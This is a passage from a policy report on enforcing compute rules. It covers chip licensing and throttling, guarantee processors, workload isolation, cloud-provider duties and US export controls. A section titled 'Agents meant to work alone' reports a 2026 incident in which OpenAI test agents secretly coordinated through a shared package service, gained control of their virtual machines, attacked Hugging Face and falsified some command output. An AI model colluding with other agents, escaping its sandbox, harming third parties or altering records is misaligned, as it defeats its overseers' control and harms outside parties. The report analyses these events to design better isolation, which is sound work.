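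Similar licences exist for commercial purposes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives the example of Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a firmware-only proof of concept for AI chips in three months, and he inferred from public documents that the H100 probably already had the necessary security features. This approach is vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie and Aarne warn that a well-timed electrical disturbance can make an unprotected chip accept altered firmware, although doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult.

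### The power to refuse a licence

Whoever signs the licences can shut down a data centre by not signing new ones, and could use that power for purposes unrelated to the rule, such as pressuring another country in a trade dispute. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement. The power would belong mostly to the few states that produce advanced chips, and states that import them would probably resist.

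Chinese regulators have already objected to the idea. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. A few days later, Nvidia published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, saying that its chips do not have kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Petrie had suggested in 2024 that manufacturers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. That incentive disappears if those customers refuse to buy chips with an off-switch.

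Advocates of licensing usually reply that several parties should have to sign. This can prevent abuse, but the result depends on how many signatures a chip needs. If the United States and China must both sign, neither can permit a forbidden run alone, but either can shut down the other's chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, neither can shut the chips down alone, but either can permit any run. Requiring three signatures out of five is a compromise, because it takes three states to permit a forbidden run and three refusals to stop a lawful one.

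*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) allows for all these kinds of arrangement. It also suggests a set of basic permissions that would remain in force when a licence expired. Small clusters and certain approved workloads could keep running, which would limit the damage a hostile authority could do. But these permissions would be hard to change later, so a loophole in them might be permanent.

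The authority also has to protect the keys. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted copies in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

### Counting operations

The thresholds in the model clause and the draft agreement are amounts of computation, which a meter could measure more directly than a clock could. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body give each chip a budget in FLOP. Once a chip used up its budget, it would stop or slow down severely until the authority renewed its licence.

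The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic. Ansari thinks adapting them would be the cheapest approach but also the easiest for a dishonest owner to defeat, because firmware can reach them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. He also cites another research group's assessment, which found no working prototype of an on-chip meter built for governance.

Even an accurate meter on a single chip cannot measure a whole training run. In a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,500 chips, each chip performs about 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The meters would show the same total if every chip had worked on a separate small job.

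A budget per chip must also leave room for inference. The serving chips in the *ROSE* study were doing arithmetic only 18.9% of the time, while training in the example uses half of a chip's capacity. Very roughly, a budget just large enough for that serving load would make the training run take 2.6 times as long. An operator could avoid the delay by using 2.6 times as many chips, and the meters would have to exchange records to detect this.

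### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

When a budget runs out, the chip could slow down instead of stopping. Nvidia has restricted chips by workload before, limiting cryptocurrency mining in 2021. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a chip could slow language models without much effect on other programs. The researchers, at Princeton University, simulated an Nvidia A100 and reduced ten properties of its memory system, such as size and speed, to as little as one eighth of their normal values. They then designed circuits for the four most promising cuts.

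A language model answers in two phases. It first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the reply one token at a time (decode). The table shows how much performance each phase lost at the deepest cut, and how many flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) each mechanism would add to the chip.

| What the mechanism restricts | Loss in reading the prompt | Loss in generating the reply | Added flip-flops |
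|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the cache that all cores share | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Speed of response of that cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Rate at which the cache sends data | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to each core's own fast memory | 63% | 17% | None |

The phases react differently because they use memory differently. While reading a prompt, the chip applies the same weights to thousands of tokens, so it benefits from keeping data in a large cache. It also has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits for data, so delays matter little. While generating a response, it applies each weight to only one new token per conversation, so it gains little from a large cache but has to wait through every delay.

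The most effective restriction depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. The researchers varied this number from 128 to 4,096 and found that the best restriction changed somewhere between 512 and 1,024. The throttle therefore acts on the shape of a computation, regardless of what information the model contains. The chip multiplies matrices of the same size whether a model is answering a question about a virus or an equally long one about a recipe, so no throttle setting could slow one answer without slowing the other.

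The throttle slows language models more than it slows many other programs. Ma and colleagues tested it on six of these, including simulations and graphics, and most slowed far less than the language model. One simulation that relied on the cores' own memory was an exception. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program.

The study did not include training, but training also processes many tokens together, so it would probably respond much as prompt reading does. If so, shrinking the cache to hinder training would also make the chatbot slower to read long prompts, while slowing the cache's response would delay the chatbot's replies and barely affect training. A throttle is therefore poorly suited to a rule that permits inference and forbids training on the same chip. It would also only delay a forbidden run. If training lost 80% of its performance, the run that passes 10²⁴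 FLOP on the 24th night would take nearly four months to reach that total.

All four restrictions can change setting within one clock cycle. Reducing the cache took the longest to have its full effect, about 80,000 cycles. That is 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed, although the paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake. The throttle cannot decide when to act, so Ma and colleagues leave that decision either to a separate detector on the chip, which would require advances in understanding models, or to a signed command from a trusted authority. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, so the simulation does not test whether the throttle resists tampering.

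### Approved programs

A chip could also be designed to run only programs that an authority had approved. AI chips with secure boot already run only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Petrie and colleagues outline a way to extend this to whole workloads. An authority would sign a particular model together with its safeguards, or a common scientific simulation, and chips could run those workloads without an operating licence. Owners who mainly serve existing models might then need a licence only if they wanted to develop new ones.

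A list of approved programs suits a separation rule better than the mechanisms above, because a serving cluster's list would not include training programs. If the signature covered the exact weights, the cluster also could not generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because each update would produce new weights without a signature. Traffic caps have difficulty preventing such work. The list would not prevent someone from collecting an approved model's replies and training another model on them elsewhere.

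Exact matching works better for approving programs than for banning them. An operator can easily evade a ban on a named model by changing its weights, but a chip that runs only approved programs would refuse the changed model. However, honest operators would also need a new signature from the authority for every change to the model or its software, so a company that updated its service weekly would need one every week.

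Deciding whether the authority may withdraw an approval is also difficult. Petrie and colleagues suggest making some approvals irrevocable to protect owners from abuse, but acknowledge that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release. If approvals can expire, the authority regains the power to shut down a service. Petrie and colleagues also warn that an international rule would become ineffective if individual states could approve their own workloads.

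### Guarantee processors

The most adaptable proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues would enclose the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second, general-purpose processor. All data and instructions would pass through this second processor on their way in or out. Its rules would be software, so the parties could change them without replacing the chip. It could also stop the chip if the owner failed to install a required update, which might be due every three months, for example.

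To limit a training run, the guarantee processors would attach signed receipts to the results that chips pass to one another. Each receipt records how many operations went into a result, such as a set of gradients. When a chip combines results from others, its guarantee processor adds up their receipts without counting any work twice, and blocks the next step if it would take the total over the limit. The processors can prove that the run stayed below the limit without revealing the exact total or the model.

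Receipts could also help prove that forbidden work did not happen. An operator would show that the recorded workloads accounted for a data centre's whole capacity, leaving none for a secret run.

Guarantee processors could also restrict where a particular model runs by encrypting its weights so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a state that wants to show that its civilian models run only in known civilian data centres. An operator could similarly confine the virology module from the earlier example to a restricted cluster. The encrypted module would still be easy to copy, but chips outside the cluster could not decrypt it.

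A guarantee processor still could not detect how people use the results. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a search for security flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer might also divide a large system into smaller models, each below the limit. Co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple originally proposed that devices would enforce agreed rules without reporting to any authority. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least at first, and that early devices would need occasional inspections and a register of their owners.

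This design relies entirely on a single processor and its enclosure. Ansari thinks one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but calls it a single point of failure. He adds that nobody has published measurements of how much the processor would slow the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and that the device could lock if their outputs differed. In their example, this raises the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs.

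The enclosure's required strength depends on whether the promise concerns past or future use. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough to verify past use, because inspectors can find the damage. A promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rule, but a false alarm could then destroy an expensive chip. Ansari favours revealing tampering over trying to make it impossible. He reasons that even a state could not secretly alter thousands of chips one at a time, and compares this standard to nuclear inspection.

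Aarne and Petrie would also examine about one in every thousand finished devices in detail. The chance of finding at least one altered device among *n* is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that sampling catches at least one altered device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them and 78% if there are 1,500, but only 1.6% if there are 16. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a large secret training run but a poor one against model theft, which may need only one altered device.

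### Readiness and the chips already in use

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. He based the ratings on published research, without a panel of experts. Some mechanisms appear more than once because they have simple and advanced versions.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' records, workload classification with cooperative operators, coarse power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, access control by cloud companies, export controls, licensing based on reports |
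| Near-term | Classification that resists evasion, customer identity checks, location checks by software, chip registers, attestation with commercial hardware, external networking limits, control of the chip supply chain |
| Requires research and development | On-chip metering, attestation of AI workloads, proof of how a model was trained, guarantee processors, attestation that resists states, off-switches, remote disablement, licensing enforced by hardware |
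| Speculative | Joint cryptographic control of training runs, networking limits inside chips, political acceptance of remote disablement |

Most of the mechanisms in this section need further research. Joint control of training runs, which could answer the objection about abuse of power, is even less ready. Requiring several signatures is easier than settling the open questions, which, according to Ansari, include who would choose the signatories and what should happen when one of them does not respond.

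Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another 4 years to spread. If the companies began in January 2027, the process would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years, including one to four years of design and the time new chips take to displace old ones at the frontier of AI development. Ansari warns that the opportunity could close before then, because in his pessimistic scenario new chip factories and distributed training weaken the leverage over manufacturers by about 2032.

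Older chips keep working after they are no longer competitive, and even a small group of them can do substantial further training of an existing model. Some installed chips could receive licensing through a firmware update. Petrie suggests that governments require the update, or make it a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. The update would have to prevent owners from reinstalling the old firmware.

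A company other than the chip's manufacturer could add a guarantee processor to existing servers, for example by replacing the network card. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one version could be ready in less than two years. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale use by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still knew of no device that anyone had built and tested against physical attack. Added parts are easier to separate from the chip than built-in ones, so they would need their own enclosure.

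Aarne and Petrie propose registering and monitoring powerful chips that lack the mechanism, so that nobody can assemble them into a secret cluster. A separation rule could go further and keep these chips in small pods with traffic caps until their owners fit them with a guarantee processor.

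## Isolating workloads on shared machines

A rule can let two workloads share hardware if neither can read the other's data or affect its results. This is called logical separation, while physical separation gives each workload its own equipment. With logical separation, the operator doesn't have to buy a second set of chips, but compliance depends on the software and chip features that keep the workloads apart.

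Most isolation technology protects a tenant from a hostile neighbour. A separation rule may also have to stop workloads from cooperating, such as a training run and a service that covertly supplies it with data. That is harder because both sides can work together to use any channel the designers overlooked.

### What each layer separates

Suppose the chatbot and the night customer's training run now use the same servers at the same time. The operator can choose from seven layers of isolation and combine several of them.

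| Layer | What it keeps apart | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and containers | Files and running programs | Operating system, chip drivers, hardware |
| Virtual machines | Operating systems | The software that divides the machine, hardware, administrators |
| Partitioned chip | Arithmetic units, memory and most of the cache | Some circuits, the driver, the server |
| Confidential computing | Data in use, even from administrators | The chip, the manufacturer's keys, the timing and volume of traffic |
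| Wiping between tenants | An earlier tenant's data from a later tenant | The same hardware, at different times |
| Dedicated servers | Everything inside the server | Cluster network, storage, management systems |
| Disconnected network | All electronic links to the outside | Building, power, staff and anything they carry in |

A container packages a program with the files it needs and hides the rest of the machine from it. All containers on a server use the same kernel, the core of the operating system, so one flaw there can expose every tenant. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, and software called a hypervisor divides the hardware among them. The hypervisor usually gives an attacker fewer openings than a kernel does, but the server's administrators can normally still read a tenant's memory.

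Neither method divides the AI chip itself. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, introduced with the A100 in 2020, splits a chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own arithmetic units and share of the memory. The night customer could have three-sevenths of the arithmetic units on every chip, and the chatbot could have the rest. The operator has to stop the work in the affected parts before changing the division, so the feature suits steady demand better than demand that changes by the minute.

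Confidential computing protects a workload from the operator as well as from other tenants. The hardware encrypts data that passes between the server's processor and the AI chip, and blocks outside access to the chip's protected memory. Before sending anything secret, the tenant asks for an attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about the software it is running:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets others check its signatures.
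2. When the chip starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of the firmware it loads.
3. The tenant sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the number and the fingerprint.
5. The tenant checks the report, and only then sends the key that unlocks its data or model.

As in the off-switch design, the random number makes old reports useless. A verifier could use the same procedure to confirm that a chip is running in protected mode, but not to determine what the tenant is doing inside. By using protected mode, an operator required to keep training off its serving chips would lose the ability to inspect the night customer's work. The attestation would have to cover the workload too, which Ansari says needs further research.

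Baker and colleagues think security features in the chip could eventually leave less room for error than any other verification method they examine. But engineers would first have to find a way to prove which code and data a chip used, even if its owner tries to obscure them. They would also need to check that the finished chip matches its published design, and chips that turned out to be insecure might need replacing.

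When tenants take turns on the same machine, it matters that each tenant's data is wiped. For stored data, the US military relies partly on cryptographic erasure, in which the customer encrypts everything with keys that it alone controls and later destroys the keys, leaving the data on the disk but unreadable. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) warns customers against using one key for large amounts of data, since destroying it could also make data they wanted to keep unreadable. Destroying keys doesn't remove unencrypted data from a chip's working memory, so the operator has to overwrite that data before the next tenant starts.

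Dedicated servers remove the shared memory and kernel, but a tenant who needs one chip has to take a server with eight and leave seven idle. A disconnected network goes further by removing the paths through which software normally reaches a machine, so staff have to inspect every update and carry it in.

### Leaks between tenants

Researchers have found weaknesses in most of these layers. In July 2025, the security company Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's software for connecting containers to its chips. The flaw could have let a malicious container take control of the whole server and reach other customers' data and models. Nvidia released a corrected version.

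In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a leak caused by incomplete wiping of memory. On some chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could read data that another left in the chip's fast local memory. The researchers used the leak to reconstruct a language model's replies to another user. Nvidia's chips were not affected. Qualcomm and Imagination issued fixes, Apple corrected the problem in its newest processors, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory.

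Partitioning a chip can also leave some components shared. In 2023, US computer scientists reported that Multi-Instance GPU did not divide the table that the chip uses to look up memory addresses. Two programs in separate parts of a chip could send each other data by changing how quickly the table responded. Because both programs have to take part, the risk is small for a tenant who only wants privacy, but real under a rule that forbids two workloads from communicating.

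Other researchers have altered another workload's data without reading it. In July 2025, a University of Toronto team showed that intensive use of one area of memory on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation chip, could change bits in another area. Changing a single bit was enough to ruin an image-recognition model. Nvidia advised users to switch on error correction, which somewhat reduces speed and available memory.

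The harm from a leak depends on its speed and on what data it carries. At an illustrative rate of 1 kB/s, a 32-byte encryption key would leak in a thirtieth of a second and the 100 MB virology module in 28 hours, but the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-weight model would take 63 years. An operator may therefore accept a slow leak beside a very large model, as long as the keys are somewhere else.

Confidential computing has a different weakness, which is physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. Someone with those keys could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, which is how the researchers also defeated Nvidia's protection. Intel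 and AMD do not promise to resist physical attacks of this kind, so they offered no fix.

That exclusion is reasonable for a tenant worried about hackers on the internet. A verifier who distrusts the operator is in a worse position, because the operator owns the building and can open the servers at any time. Attestation would then need support from locked enclosures or unannounced inspections.

### The Pentagon's rules for shared hardware

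The DISA guide of January 2025 sets out when the US Defense Department considers logical separation enough at each of the impact levels mentioned earlier.

| Impact level | Information | Who may share the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified, without special controls | Anyone |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified | Anyone, with strong virtual separation and monitoring |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified and unclassified national security systems | Defense Department and other federal tenants only |
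| 6 | Classified up to Secret | Defense Department and other federal tenants with Secret work, in approved facilities |

At level 4, the provider must supply evidence that a customer cannot reach another customer's data, virtual machines or virtual network on the same hardware, and must be able to detect attempts to do so. Levels 5 and 6 admit only federal tenants, which excludes state and local governments. Federal tenants need only logical separation from one another, even at level 6.

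The need for physical separation depends on who else uses the machine. DISA's reasons for separation apply largely regardless of how good a particular hypervisor is. Flaws in the virtualisation software or the provider's own privileged staff could open a back door. Police who seize a commercial customer's data might also take military data stored on the same device. Similarly, a verifier who removes a server as evidence might take other customers' data with it, which is a practical reason to keep regulated workloads on their own hardware.

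Physical separation applies to servers, storage, the network between them and the systems that manage them. It extends to the room only at level 6, so level 5 machines may stand in the same hall as commercial ones. Level 6 requires a closed environment in a building approved for classified work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, serves levels 4 and 5 from its government regions and level 6 from a separate "Secret Region".

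The separation requirement at level 5 has changed and may change again. Before June 2024, the rules described a way to run level 5 work on physically separate machines inside a level 4 service. InfusionPoints (2024), a compliance consultancy, noted that the revised text no longer listed this as acceptable. The January 2025 guide is not entirely consistent. Its introduction to the subject permits logical separation from outside infrastructure at levels 2, 4 and 5, but the passage on level 5 requires physical separation from non-federal tenants and carries a note that it is under review. Microsoft tells its customers that level 5 requires physical separation.

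DISA issued a newer release on 30 June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) says its main changes concern people. The release treats all provider staff with system access as administrators, and at levels 4 to 6 they all now need a government background investigation. An escort is enough for a cleaner who enters the building, but not for an engineer who logs in. InfusionPoints warns that shared support queues, on-call rotas and outside vendors can give access to people the provider has not counted. A drafter who specifies separate machines should therefore also list who can log in to both.

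A provider needs an authorisation from DISA before its service opens, and from level 4 upwards an approved assessor examines the service every year. Between these assessments, the provider scans for vulnerabilities monthly and reports the results. Schellman, an audit firm, notes that the department also has the right to carry out penetration tests, or trial break-ins, at level 6. If a provider wants to manage customers' encryption keys, the National Security Agency spends at least three months examining the system. The agency tests the platform directly where possible and otherwise accepts the provider's own statements.

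Customers must also put unclassified national security information in an approved level 5 service, according to a checklist on STIG Viewer (2024), a site that republishes the department's technical requirements. The checklist rates the severity of failing to do so as "high". Compliance is simple to check. An assessor can also compare a list of dedicated servers with the machines in the hall, whereas proving that logical separation works requires looking for undiscovered flaws.

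### Agents meant to work alone

The military rules guard against outside hackers, other customers and the provider's own staff. In July 2026, an attack came from the operator's own AI agents. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting a known software flaw. It ran the models as agents, which work on a task by themselves using software tools, and gave each agent its own sandbox, a closed environment with restricted network access.

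In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what happened over six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

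The agents found one another without breaking out of their sandboxes. All the sandboxes fetched software from the same internal package service, Artifactory, which OpenAI had set up so that agents would not contact the internet directly. Artifactory's makers had not designed it to hide one user's activity from another. Agents noticed traces of other agents' downloads, then left messages through the service, using only the permissions they needed to install software.

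An interconnect limit would probably not have helped. If the messages and files averaged 1 kB, all 70,000 would have totaled 70 MB, which could pass through the MIRI trial's 1 MB/s cap in 70 seconds. A cap can keep chips from training together, but agents need little bandwidth to share plans and passwords as text.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package service in mid-May. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because many workloads used the same login. On 26 June, agents in a test gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the improvised message board, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

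The service failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the known flaws, but kept the shared service in place when it resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to pass messages through the package service. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and another did the same that night. OpenAI's network controls stopped the second agent from reaching the internet directly, so it went through the package service instead.

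The incident also affects how far a verifier can trust records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had replaced the output of some commands in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, always in what looked like small tests, though the researchers may have missed more elaborate cases. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements conflict unless they refer to different records. Either way, a workload that can control its own sandbox can tamper with records made inside it, so the operator should keep the authoritative log elsewhere.

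Some workloads were much more likely than others to cause trouble. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and at least some of those were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the discussion. An operator could use these facts to decide which runs need stronger barriers, though it may not know in advance which tasks are impossible.

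### What OpenAI changed

After linking its agents to the attack on 20 July, OpenAI began requiring a small virtual machine for every workload in this research environment. At first it also denied every workload outbound network access. It blocked the package service and later removed it from the environment. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads of the internal model that did most of the hacking and locked down the model's weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives.

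Removing the package service was probably the most important of these steps for isolation. Stronger virtual machines would have made the escapes of 9 July harder, but the agents had exchanged messages without escaping. Workloads still need software packages. A safer replacement would give each run its own read-only copy of the packages and delete it afterwards, so that no run could leave anything for another.

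CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will also restrict network access in its tests, isolate risky projects and alert staff within 30 minutes of certain problems. In its own account, OpenAI concludes that no single control is reliable, so it wants several independent barriers for each purpose. It plans to run regular automated security tests because routine changes to a system can accidentally open gaps.

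Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The models' behaviour also matters. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public chatbot could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. As a crude estimate, that would have cut the 700 attackers in the July incident to fewer than seven. But one agent's discovery can spread to all the others, so a separation rule should not rely on good behaviour either.

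### Choosing between logical and physical separation

A drafter can work through these questions for each pair of workloads.

1. Could the operator undo the harm from a single leak? Stolen weights or secrets are gone for good and justify dedicated servers. If the worst outcome is a slower service or a failed job, logical separation is usually enough.
2. Would the workloads gain from cooperating? If so, the operator has to remove shared services and storage, and shouldn't put the workloads on parts of the same chip.
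3. Can either workload find new software flaws? A model under test for hacking needs its own servers and network, with its safeguards switched on wherever the test allows.
4. What else do the workloads share? The operator should list logins, package services, caches, backup systems and monitoring tools, then give each workload its own or explain why sharing is safe.
5. Does the rule trust the operator? If it doesn't, confidential computing is too weak without control over physical access to the machines.
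6. Does the work need an outside connection? If it can run on data and software loaded beforehand, a disconnected network removes many of the paths that a verifier would otherwise have to test.
7. How will the verifier test the barrier? For physical separation, it can inspect machines and cables. For logical separation, the rule should require repeated break-in attempts from inside each workload and oblige the operator to suspend the work when one succeeds.

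Under these criteria, the chatbot and an ordinary night customer could share servers if virtual machines separated them and the operator wiped the chips between jobs. If the customer did not trust the operator, confidential computing would add some protection. A hacking test like ExploitGym would need its own servers on a disconnected network, even if the same company ran the test and owned the chatbot.

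## Assigning workloads to different operators

Two workloads at one company share its administrators and managers even when they run on separate servers, and the only records a verifier can check are the company's own. Requiring different operators for the workloads changes who holds the passwords and who is accountable for a breach, even if the hardware stays the same.

Suppose the night customer's training run moves from the 2,000-chip cluster to another company's data centre. No single engineer can then copy data from one workload to the other. If the two companies cooperate anyway, each will probably have a contract, an invoice or a network log that mentions the other, and the verifier can compare these records. The new operator gains nothing from the chatbot's success, but it depends on the training customer's rent, so it may not want to ask awkward questions.

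### Staff, subsidiaries and independent companies

The mildest form of operator separation is to give each workload its own staff within one company. This guards against a careless or dishonest engineer, but not against senior managers, who can give orders to every team.

A subsidiary has its own directors, accounts and legal liability, so a court can more easily establish who was responsible. But the parent company usually appoints the directors and may run the computer systems for the whole group. A rule that required only "different legal entities" would let a company comply by registering a new subsidiary. US export rules avoid this by basing the test on the ultimate parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November remote-access rule, says a note in the rule appears to cover control as well as ownership. A separation rule needs a similar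 test and a definition of control, because an investor with 30% of two operators might influence both without being the parent of either.

Assigning workloads to independent companies provides the strongest separation, but those companies may still share a supplier. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic worked with both Amazon's and Google's clouds. If a rival developer also rents from one of them, the two developers share an operator despite having different owners. Operators with different owners may also use the same maintenance contractor or management software. A contractor with logins at two companies could connect their workloads, much as the package service connected OpenAI's agents. Each operator should therefore list the suppliers that can log in to its machines or update their software. The drafter can then forbid the overlaps that matter most, although operators would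 struggle to avoid sharing a chip manufacturer.

It is not always obvious who the operator is, because one company may own the building, another the servers, and a third may decide which jobs run. According to an advisory on Mondaq, even data centres that only house their tenants' servers can be liable under export controls for restricted chips or customers that a tenant or subtenant brings in. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule makes this explicit by applying to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. A separation rule should likewise say which duties fall on the landlord, the owner of the servers and the company that schedules the jobs.

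### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Banks identify their customers, keep records of payments, ask about suspicious ones and freeze accounts. Heim and colleagues want companies that rent out computing power to do the equivalent for AI. A few of these companies serve many AI developers, so a regulator could oversee a large part of the industry through them.

Heim and colleagues propose that a cloud company secure models and data against theft, keep records, verify what customers say and enforce the rules. Record keeping is largely passive, since the company only has to store data such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. To verify a customer's claims, the company compares those data with what the customer declared. Enforcement can mean closing an account, but also suspending one workload or reducing the number of chips until the customer explains itself. The proposal keeps verification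 and enforcement separate because the evidence for a penalty may come from elsewhere, such as the police.

A cloud company can learn a good deal without reading its customers' data:

| Information | What it helps to establish | How easily a customer can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, login locations | Who the customer is | Much of it can be faked |
| Chips rented and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Very hard or impossible to alter |
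| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether the work looks like training or inference | Possible, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of individual chips | The same, in more detail | Possible, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model settings | Exactly what the customer is doing | The company normally cannot inspect these |

An operator can clear many customers from billing records alone. Fifty H100s can perform at most about 3 × 10²² operations in a week at their 16-bit speed, or 6 × 10²² at 8 bits. A customer who rents them for a week cannot complete a run of 10²³ FLOP, the limit in the model clause, unless part of the run happens elsewhere. The operator needs to look more closely only at larger or longer rentals.

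Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often already collected data on power, traffic and chip activity, mainly to improve their services. Even if these data perfectly revealed the type of workload, some separation rules would require more information. The operator might know that 1,500 chips were training a model without knowing whether it modeled viruses or customer complaints. For the same reason, the operator can easily cut off a customer but cannot block only the customer's forbidden models.

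Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove particular facts about their code or data. Until then, a rule about capability or end use has to rely on declarations and outside evidence. Heim and colleagues would let companies withhold most records unless required to share them under existing legal powers, with automatic reports perhaps reserved for cases such as large training runs. This limits the intrusion on customers, but a regulator may not learn of a problem until it has a reason to ask.

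The gatekeeper must also be independent of the customer. Heim and colleagues observed that the most advanced AI research took place at or with the largest cloud companies. A company that verifies its own training run is only reporting on itself, so the rule should then require an outside operator or an auditor with direct access to the records.

### US law after January 2025

Executive Order 14110 had begun to turn part of this proposal into law. Besides the reports on foreign customers mentioned earlier, it led the Commerce Department to propose in January 2024 that US cloud companies verify those customers' identities. Heim and colleagues wanted to include domestic customers who used enough computing power for the most advanced models, and then to add duties to verify and enforce. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized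 AGI Project*, describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development.

Customer checks returned in November 2026 through export law, but for different companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its rule as covering computing power in foreign data centres. A US cloud company that rents chips in Texas to a Chinese firm therefore appears to fall outside the rule, since it exports no hardware. The 2024 proposal would have required that company to identify its customer.

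Congress has considered ways to extend the controls. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), which suggests that they have no general duty to report it now. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented computing power. The House has passed it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters story from early December, still describes the bill as a proposal and says several lawmakers want to attach chip measures to the annual defence bill.

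### Rules that sort customers and uses

Several US measures already treat customers differently according to who they are or what they want the chips for.

| Measure | Date | What it provides | Status at the end of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on chips "for an entity" in a listed country | October 2023 | A licence for advanced chips exported for a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another listed country | In force, with a dispute over rented chips | Holland & Knight |
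| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Worldwide licences for advanced chips and a control on model weights | Never enforced, repealed in November 2026 | National Law Review |
| Gulf agreements | May 2025 | Large chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with strict security and reporting duties for a select group of users | Exports to the Emirates need a licence unless only preapproved entities take part | Mondaq, Holland & Knight |
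| Approvals for China | December 2025 | Exports of certain advanced chips to customers in mainland China | Nvidia said in August 2026 that its sales to Chinese data centres were near zero | Mondaq, The Standard |
| Remote-access rule | November 2026 | A licence when a foreign data centre gives companies from listed countries more than 12 million units of processing performance | In force, open for comment until January 2027 | Morrison Foerster |

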